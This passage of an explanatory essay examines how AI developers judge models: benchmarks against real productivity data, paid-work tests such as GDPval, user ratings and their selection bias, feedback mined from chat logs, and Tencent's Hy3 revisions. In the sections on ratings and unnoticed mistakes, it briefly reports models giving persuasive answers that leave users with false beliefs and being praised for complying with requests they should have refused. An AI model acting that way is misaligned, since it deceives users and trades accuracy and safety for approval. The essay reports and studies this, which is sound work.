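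He and colleagues found little sign that engineers gamed the public target, which they could have done by cutting each change in two to double the count. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. But people reviewed 68% of pull requests by the end, down from 89% before the target, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. By April 2026, a merge at this company was therefore weaker evidence of good code than a year earlier, and much weaker than approval from METR's maintainers. The steady rate of reversals is some evidence that sudden failures did not become more common, but it would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

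Three new Claude models came out during the study, and reviewers regarded two of them as large advances in coding. In the company's records, AI users' lead over their colleagues did not grow after any of these releases. This is only weak evidence against the models' scores as a guide to useful work, because few developers still worked without AI (36 after the last release) and the records don't show who used which model.

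Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI further towards the customer. They matched developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. The increase shrank at almost every step from typing code to releasing a product:

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, relative to output without |
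|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The usual summary is that coding activity rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the first figure includes agents that work autonomously. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

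Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, one stage looks like this:

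Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the input from the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the output. When X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If H stays fixed, doubling X raises Y to only about 1.21, and Y can't exceed 1.26 however large X gets.

A weak effect on releases therefore doesn't show that coding scores were wrong. A new model might produce twice as much sound code, as expected from its scores, while the company ships only about a fifth more software because the same people still have to review it. The model's developer could still learn from that result, because if review is the bottleneck, code that is easy to check may be worth more to customers than another few points on a coding benchmark.

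Even the extra releases may not benefit customers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data aren't enough to tell which.

Activity, accepted work and value are therefore separate measures, and AI can increase activity without adding much value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made tasks three times as fast but multiplied the value of respondents' work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard they would never have bothered with before, which counts as a large time saving but adds little value. These estimates are self-reported, and METR's own trial is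 a good reason to treat them with caution.

Counts of merged code can also overstate useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, but some colleagues dispute the assumptions behind that estimate, which include unchanged code quality. The research group Epoch AI instead has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change merged into OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's work came to more than 24 hours. These estimates measure effort better than a count does, but they don't show whether anyone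 needed the changes.

### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmark designers try to measure the value of a model's work more directly by using tasks that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and many require a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. These judgements are noisy, since pairs of human graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

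GDPval's main limitation is that its tasks are one-shot, with all the background in the request and no client to question. Yao criticised other benchmarks for the same limitation. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell.

Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks itself and lets models browse the web and use a command line. In its newer results, published as *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three models. The ratings also use one model as the fixed reference point, so unlike the original score, they don't show how often the leader would beat a professional.

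The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on much longer jobs. Its 240 freelance projects include architecture, game development and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

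When the index first appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error and could easily be luck.

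GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real professional work, but in late 2025 the best score was close to 50% on GDPval and under 3% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's longer projects and more demanding formats probably account for much of the difference. So neither percentage measures the share of paid work that AI could take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

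Coding benchmarks have moved in the same direction. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private tasks from real projects and, according to Artificial Analysis, judges a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. METR had to pay people to make that judgment for SWE-bench.

An open-world evaluation replaces the fixed set of tasks with one long job in the real world, such as publishing an app, and people study the record of everything the agent did. They may find failures that no test designer would have thought of, but a single job is a very small sample, and conditions may have changed by the time the next model tries it.

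A company with its own users can also check a benchmark against what those users do. Cursor, for example, could score two checkpoints on CursorBench, then run an A/B test to see whether programmers keep more of the edits from the higher-scoring one. If the benchmark and the test often favored different checkpoints, Cursor would know that its benchmark needed different tasks, or that programmers were keeping code for reasons other than quality.

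### What benchmarks do better

Evidence from use arrives too late for a developer that has to choose a checkpoint this week. The software company took ten months to reach its target, and by then three new models had come out. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that economy-wide figures on adoption and growth also lag behind what a technology can do, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread.

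A benchmark can also help a developer find a fault and test a repair before customers encounter the fault and complain. On GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general instruction telling the model to turn its files into images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, and the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%. Graders also preferred the model's work more often when the researchers combined the instruction with some changes to the agent's tools and a step that picked the best of four attempts.

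Outsiders can also use a public benchmark for their own studies. METR was able to compare five models with the original human fixes because SWE-bench contains both the tasks and the fixes. He et al., by contrast, can publish their analysis code but not the company's data, so nobody else can rerun the study or test another developer's model under the same conditions.

Usage data is also hard to interpret because people choose whether to use AI. At the software company, early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted it, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed that difference to AI. In its survey report, METR lists this selection effect as the typical weakness of data from wide deployment, and describes benchmarks as standardised and cheap to rerun but prone to overstate what models can do in practice. Randomised trials avoid some of these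 problems, but they are very expensive and, as METR's second trial showed, hard to run when people refuse to work without the tools.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which gives some protection against being misled by any one of them. Claude Fable 5.2 beats its predecessor on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the office work in GDPval-AA, where it scores 1830 to its predecessor's 1767. If Anthropic had trained the model only for one kind of test, the improvement should have been harder to find on the other. However, agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence when they all miss the same problems. A dozen coding benchmarks that relied on hidden tests could all rank GPT-5 above Claude 4 Opus, and the people who had to maintain the code might still prefer Claude's.

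## What users' ratings and behaviour reveal

A developer can find out whose code maintainers prefer by asking them or by watching what they do with it. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the developer infers a judgement, such as deleting most of the model's work. The table lists the most common signals of both kinds, with explicit feedback in the first three rows.

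| Signal | What the developer records | Usual inference | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on an answer | The answer was good or bad | Within minutes |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user picked | That answer was better | As soon as the user has read both |
| Written complaint | The user's own words | The answer had the fault they describe | Minutes, or longer if the fault takes time to appear |
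| Rephrased or repeated request | The next message | The first answer missed the point | Minutes |
| Copying | A click or keystroke | The answer was useful | Minutes |
| Editing or deleting | The difference between what the model wrote and what the user kept | The removed parts were poor | Minutes to weeks |
| Abandoning a session | A lack of further activity | The model failed | After a waiting period that the developer chooses |
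| Returning later | A new session | The product is valuable | Days to weeks |

### Ratings, choices and complaints

Users' ratings and choices can give developers a wrong impression of a model's answers. A user may click thumbs-down because the model refused to help forge a prescription, even though its developer wanted it to refuse. A user who asks about a drug's side effects and is shown two answers may pick the one with the longer list, unaware that one of the effects is invented. Side-by-side choices also show only which answer the user preferred, and both might be bad.

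A written complaint is more informative, but it may reflect only one person's wishes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The model could not have known this, and most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe.

The same paper measures how much more a detailed complaint helps a model correct its answer than a click does. The researchers had a model insert errors into good answers to difficult questions, then had the same model and a weaker one try to improve the answers. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of errors they fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points. Describing the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and explaining how to fix it by 9 to 32. The weaker model gained more in each case.

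Detailed complaints are also rarer than simple ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback before. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the model's performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. At the time, users could not change submitted feedback, so they could not take back a thumbs-up if they later found a mistake in the answer.

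### What behaviour can mean

Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from users, so developers can collect far more of it, but it is harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a birthday poem five times may like all five and want a choice. A person may copy an answer to check it elsewhere, or to show a colleague how bad it is. A programmer may delete good code because a client has cancelled the feature. Cursor still rewards its model for edits that users keep. These misleading cases matter less when they are rare and affect all versions of a model equally.

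Abandoned sessions are especially ambiguous, because users stop typing both when they get a complete answer and when they give up in frustration. The developer can look for clues in the last few messages, but often the session contains only one request and one answer.

Return visits seem a safer sign of satisfaction, since people tend to stop using products that don't help them, but they can also indicate dependence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a group of Claude conversations in which users consulted the model compulsively, even after saying they intended to act independently. To study dependence, researchers have to ask people directly. In a four-week trial that OpenAI describes, a team from the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users report on their loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

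Some researchers have recorded behaviour in finer detail to learn more from it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to estimate where they looked as they read a model's answers. A model that predicted the workers' preferences was right 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% with the mouse and gaze data. The gain is useful, but the group was small and paid to take part, and ordinary users may not want a chatbot to track their eyes.

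### Selection bias in ratings

Only a small share of users rate answers, and they aren't a random sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Of 100,000 users, 90,000 are satisfied and 900 of these click thumbs-up. The other 10,000 are dissatisfied and 400 of these click thumbs-down. Only 900 of the 1,300 ratings, or about 69%, are positive. In general, the positive share is

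q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

where q is the share of users who are satisfied, r₊ is the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, and r₋ is the share of dissatisfied users who do.

This figure can change while the model stays the same. If the developer makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, so that 2% of satisfied users click it, the positive share rises to 82% even though no more users are satisfied. The figure can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a new model satisfies 92% of users, but its remaining failures are so irritating that 6% of dissatisfied users now leave a rating. The positive share falls from 69% to 66%. An A/B test would not remove this error, because the new model has changed who leaves a rating.

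Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions at odds with their own values, became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model or its users had changed, or whether a change in who rates conversations had affected Anthropic's data. If newer models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have rated conversations to complain about errors, and troubling personal conversations would have made up more of the remaining ratings.

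Developers can correct for selection bias only if they know something about who rates. In the invented example, the developer sees 900 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down from 100,000 users. It would see about the same numbers if only 69% of users were satisfied and 1.3% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users left a rating. The developer therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model is good but dissatisfied users rate more often, or the model is mediocre and both groups rate equally often.

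Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested possible corrections in a simulation. They took a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated those scores as the truth, and generated biased ratings from them. The plain average of these ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings. It also starts with rough assumptions about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave ratings. Its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points, compared with 22 to 33 for versions with only weak assumptions.

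So the correction depends heavily on those assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get the necessary figures from its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but these counts depend on both how satisfied users are and how willing they are to rate. The company would get better figures by asking a random sample of users and reminding them until most reply.

The paper also cites a deployed system with an apparent quality of 34% and a true quality of 83%. Under the simple formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating to produce that gap. That is possible, but the 83% is the result of a correction, so it doesn't independently confirm that corrections work.

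### Feedback in ordinary conversations

People who never click a feedback button may still write "that's wrong" in their next message. Researchers have looked for such reactions in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors are often testing the models. WildChat is closer to everyday use and comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations.

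In an early study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 instances of user feedback across 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased a request in 37 instances, pointed out an error in 31, with or without correcting it, and asked for something the answer should have included in 24. Only the remaining nine were positive. Users may get a better answer by correcting a model, but they gain little by thanking it.

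Later studies of WildChat disagree widely about how common feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no judgement, 17% were negative and 1% positive.

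Some of this difference probably comes from the small sample in the 2025 study, but the definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues used the categories from the 2024 study, in which a request for missing information counts as mild criticism. Peng and colleagues first counted only explicit judgements. When they later built their training data, they treated a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because it suggests the user is engaged. "Can you say more about the second point?" could therefore count against an answer in one dataset and for it in the other.

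Software has also had trouble finding the feedback. In the 2024 study, a model flagged 134 passages as feedback and was right about 58 of them, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of all feedback that it found, was 58%. Some errors were debatable. One user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer. The software marked this as a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new question. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, its precision was 61% and its recall was 36%. Peng and colleagues used a newer model and found few errors when they checked a sample of its positive and negative labels by hand.

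People don't always agree on these labels either, and they find it much easier to recognise an open complaint than to guess whether someone was satisfied. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. But people who judged the quality of interactions for an OpenAI usage study reached only 0.13, according to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*.

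### Whether the extracted feedback improves models

The 2024 study applied its software to all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 instances of feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the base models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, selecting for praise accounted for little of that gain. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest fine-tuned model beat its base model 78% of the time, and a version trained on randomly chosen conversations beat it 75% of the time.

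Praise can also be a bad guide to what a model should learn. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for agreeing to something it should have refused. They therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini either answer the original request afresh or revise the old answer to address the complaint, then trained two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, training on the revised answers gave higher scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave lower scores in all four. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes becomes worse at following clear instructions.

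Peng and colleagues had better results after more filtering. They discarded the neutral messages, kept 186,000 examples, and trained a reward model to predict how satisfied a user would be with an answer. They used its scores to train a version of Llama 3.1. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model trained on people's choices between answers.

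A few wrong labels had a large effect on safety. The researchers corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about a justified refusal. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which a smaller version of the reward model favoured the right refusal from 29% to 90%. However, they also lowered its accuracy at recognising when to answer a harmless request from 97% to 72%.

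Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that studies such as Liu's underestimate feedback because AI judges overlook the improvements. In 1,000 real cases, a strong model dealt with the user's complaint 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% when not. For a weaker model, the figures were 53% and 26%. In cases where only the version with feedback dealt with the complaint, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the weak one.

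Part of this result is built into the test, since a model that has seen a complaint is better placed to address it. The automatic check for whether the model had addressed the complaint also agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24. The experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. When only the answer the strong model wrote with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that answer 55% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust AI judges when measuring the value of feedback, including the one that scored MT-Bench and WildBench for Liu and colleagues.

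Later methods try to be more selective about what a model learns from each message. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) prompts a model to ignore small talk and new questions when it extracts suggestions. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) splits a message into changes that the task requires and changes that apply only under certain conditions. If a user writes "the total is wrong, and make it funnier", everyone needs the first change but few people need the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints in a similar way, and it classified 47.9% of them as applying to anyone who asked the same question.

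### What users add to a benchmark

User feedback shows developers which tasks people bring to a model and how often. A company might have ten coding benchmarks and none for rewriting emails, then learn from its logs that users ask for help with emails far more often than with code. Varied users also seem to provide better training data. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people performed better.

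Users also reveal in follow-up messages what their first requests left out. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who receives a chart and then asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A single-request benchmark would have to either mention the label at the start or fail the model for not guessing that the user wanted one. In real use, the developer can see whether the model makes a sensible first chart and then adds the label without spoiling the rest. According to *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), more than 40% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn.

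*Conv-to-Bench* builds a coding benchmark from these exchanges, using users' later clarifications and corrections as a guide to what a good answer should contain. But the benchmark can only include problems that someone has already noticed, and users will keep finding new ones, as they did with ChatGPT's overfamiliarity.

### Mistakes that users don't notice

Users can't complain about errors they don't notice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 answers and users notice 80 of them. Its successor makes 150, but its explanations are so convincing that users notice only 50. Complaints fall by more than a third, while unnoticed errors rise from 20 to 100. Users may also copy more of the second model's answers, edit them less and return more often. All these signals would make the new model look better, because they all depend on whether the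 same people believe what they read.

Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this problem in Claude's ratings. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. So users marked down some of the harm they recognised, but not the false beliefs they still held. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show which answers people liked. Some users may just have enjoyed being agreed with.

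A benchmark with a reliable answer key does not have this weakness, because a wrong dose or total gets no marks however persuasive the explanation. Developers can look for the same errors in real use by having experts check a random sample of conversations, including those that users rated highly. These checks take experts' time, so developers can collect far fewer of them than clicks.

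## What developers learn from professional use

When people use a model at work, experts often check its answers as part of their jobs. An accountant who asks a model for a spreadsheet of quarterly costs has to make sure the totals are right before a client sees them. If the accountant corrects a formula, and the firm's confidentiality rules let the developer see both versions, the developer can learn where the mistake was and how to fix it, which a thumbs-down on a chat answer doesn't show.

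### Evidence from work in progress

Professional tasks also tend to be longer than chats and to end in something people can check, such as a working program or a set of accounts that balances. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish, and developers can see in its log where things went wrong. Many of these steps are tool calls, structured requests that the model sends to another program, such as a database. If the model leaves out a required field, the database returns an error, and the developer can count such errors without asking anyone's opinion. Format errors are just as easy to count. A payroll system that expects "2026-07-06" may reject "6 July", although a person reading it in a chat wouldn't mind.

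Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a failure, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

Tencent (2026) reported in April that a preview of its Hy3 model had run workflows of up to 495 steps. At that length, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has less than a 1% chance of finishing without an error. The chance is about 61% at a rate of 99.9%, and about 95% at 99.99%. Agents can retry a failed step, so developers also measure how well a model recovers from errors.

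Businesses notice cost and delay more than most chat users do. Someone planning a holiday may happily wait a minute for an answer, but for a company that processes 100,000 invoices a month, every extra step adds cost and delay.

An organisation that builds a model into its product also sees the same fault repeatedly, and can often say when it occurs. OpenAI describes a product manager noticing a problem while a salesperson sees the same theme in business customers' support tickets. Fifty reports from fifty companies are much better evidence of a fault in the model than fifty from one company, because that company's own software may be the cause.

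### Fast and slow verdicts

Developers get the fastest feedback on code, because tests run in minutes and maintainers often accept or reject a change within days. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that people can test, compare and review software before releasing it, which makes coding agents unusually easy to supervise. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing the work.

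Even with code, developers often lack hard evidence that a session succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. A verified success also required at least one hard sign, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Users with at least intermediate expertise in the task achieved partial success or better in 91% to 92% of sessions, but verified success in only 28% to 33%. The gap includes partial successes and sessions that ended without firm evidence either way. The researchers also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

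In other professions, it may take years to find out whether a model's work was good. A lawyer can accept a clause that a model drafted and discover only when a dispute reaches court that the clause is ambiguous. Most badly drafted clauses never cause a dispute, so the absence of one is weak evidence of good drafting. If there is a dispute, the result also depends on the judge, the other side's lawyers and the facts of the case.

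Business strategy has the same problem, and a rough calculation shows how serious it is. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model by looking at users' results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

results for each version, where δ is the difference in the average result and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If one version passes 80% of coding tasks and the other 85%, the developer needs about 900 tasks for each and could run them in a day. Now suppose that better strategic advice raises a company's annual profit growth by one percentage point, while growth varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer would need 6,400 companies for each version and a year of waiting, by which time it would probably have replaced both models.

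Developers therefore ask experts to judge the work itself, as OpenAI does in GDPval. They can also check things that are known sooner, such as whether the cases cited in a legal memo exist or how much of the memo a senior lawyer rewrote. These checks catch many mistakes, but a memo can pass all of them and still recommend a bad settlement. Experts will also miss a mistaken assumption in the model's work, such as one about how a market works, if they share it.

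A developer that follows the most plentiful evidence will improve its models fastest at coding. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from customers' agents, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

### Tencent's Hy3

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, released a preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026 and the finished model in July. Shunyu Yao, by then Tencent's chief AI scientist, said the preview would let the company gather feedback before the official launch. He had argued a year earlier that researchers should design evaluations around real usefulness. On the preview's download page, Tencent listed tests it had built from its own business scenarios and from real users' programming work.

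Tencent put the preview into products such as Yuanbao, a chatbot, and WorkBuddy, an agent for office tasks. The company reported that in WorkBuddy and its coding counterpart, CodeBuddy, the time before an answer began fell by 54% and the total response time by 47%. It also reported a success rate above 99.99%. The announcement doesn't define success, but the term probably means that a request finished without a technical failure, because the error rates that Tencent published in July make it very unlikely that so many answers were right.

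By then Tencent had collected feedback from more than 50 products. On the finished model's download page, Tencent describes three groups of faults and what it did about them.

Tool calls and output formats from Tencent's Hy3 model were not stable enough for some products. Tencent reports that it fixed several basic reliability problems and improved the model's recovery from failed calls. It also tested Hy3 in different agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy varied by no more than 4% between frameworks. A model that works well only in its developer's own framework may fail in a customer's.

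Users also found that the model invented facts and mixed up its sources. Tencent cleaned the training data more thoroughly and added constraints in training so that the model would answer when it had evidence, say when it didn't, and keep its sources separate.

The remaining complaints were about long conversations. If a user discusses two reports and then writes "make it shorter", the model has to work out which report "it" refers to. If the user asked at the start for all prices in euros, the model should still use euros twenty messages later. Tencent adjusted supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together to improve how the model handles long conversations.

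Its internal tests showed large improvements:

| Internal measure | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (invented or unsupported claims) | 12.5% | 5.4% | 57% |
| Commonsense errors | 25.4% | 12.7% | 50% |
| Faults in conversations with several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% | 55% |

The improvement looks much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. The preview scored 74.4% and the finished model 78%, so failures fell by only about 14%. But the benchmark measures something different, and its faulty tasks leave little room for improvement at that level. The internal figures also have weaknesses. For example, a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, so the rate is hard to interpret without the share of questions the model answered.

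Tencent also ran a blind test in which 270 experts supplied tasks from their own work. Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1, a rival Chinese model. Because the test was blind and the experts chose the tasks, it is better evidence of professional usefulness than a score on a familiar benchmark. Hy3's lead was greatest in three kinds of software work, where feedback is fastest: building the visible parts of websites and apps, data and storage, and the automated testing and release of code.

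Tencent published the two averages without a margin of error, so the 0.16-point lead could be noise. Suppose each of the 270 experts rated both models on one task. If the difference between an expert's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would be 1/√270, or about 0.06, and the lead would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the lead could be luck.

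### Feedback or more training

The expert test can't show whether feedback improved Hy3, because it compares the model with a rival and not with the preview. The internal tests do compare before and after, but besides using feedback, Tencent increased the scale of reinforcement learning and used better and more varied data. Caixin Global (2026) also reports that the July model had improved post-training compute. More training often reduces errors even if nobody has complained about them. Three quite different faults, with different remedies, all fell by roughly half. A general improvement might account for much of this, though three successful repairs could produce the same pattern.

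To separate the two effects, Tencent could start from the preview's weights and train two models with the same computing power. One would use data based on the feedback, and the other an equal amount of good new data that Tencent had chosen without looking at the feedback. The total fall in the error rate E then splits into two parts:

E(preview) − E(both) = [E(preview) − E(training only)] + [E(training only) − E(both)]

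The last bracket is the contribution of feedback. The hallucination rate fell by 7.1 percentage points in total, from 12.5% to 5.4%. Feedback would account for only 0.6 of those points if the model with extra training but no feedback had a rate of 6%, and for 5.6 if that rate were 11%. Tencent's published figures are compatible with either result.

If Tencent builds its tests from the same complaints it used to choose training data, the model may improve on those cases without improving much elsewhere. Tencent could instead use feedback from 40 products for training and test both models on the other ten. An A/B test inside those ten products would show whether users noticed the difference.

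Growth in usage can't replace this comparison. In its July announcement, Tencent (2026) reported that average daily token use had risen twentyfold since the preview's launch, and that six times as many WorkBuddy users were actively choosing it. But this growth came from the preview, before most users could have tried the finished model. Tencent had also planned to add the preview to more products and offered it free for two weeks on an outside platform. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so a shift towards agent work would raise the total even if the number of satisfied users stayed the same.

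Tencent could release a better model without knowing what had made it better, but it would need to know that to decide whether to spend its next budget on collecting more feedback or on more computing power. It had little time to find out, because a preview of Hy4, a much larger successor, came out on 28 August, less than eight weeks after the finished Hy3.

### Analysing usage at scale

A developer with millions of users can't rely on product teams to report everything. Anthropic has a model sort conversations into categories, and its researchers study the totals without reading the conversations. The latest results are in the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Of the work conversations in Anthropic's chatbot and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, 20% produced documents or reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts, and 6% analyses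 or summaries. A developer can compare this mix with the tasks in its benchmarks.

The index also shows when people need particular skills from a model. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer that released a model in early April without testing it on tax questions would take an avoidable risk.

However, categories and totals don't measure how good the answers were. The index finds that tasks typical of better-paid occupations usually consume more tokens, but it counts those tokens whether or not the answers are correct. Marketing managers, for example, earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their work use about 2.5 times as many tokens. Pharmacists are an exception to the pattern. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their work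 use only about a twentieth as many tokens.

Users' behaviour is also hard to compare across products. The median chatbot or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single request from the user. People may just be using the products differently, but a developer that treated every follow-up message as a sign of dissatisfaction would conclude that Claude Code writes far better articles.

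Anthropic's research on agents similarly suggests that interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily mean users are less satisfied. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. But experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt.

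The company had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32%, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user already had enough help, in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, they had changed their mind about what they wanted. A developer who penalized the model for every interruption in training would also penalize it when it had already helped enough or when the user had changed their mind.

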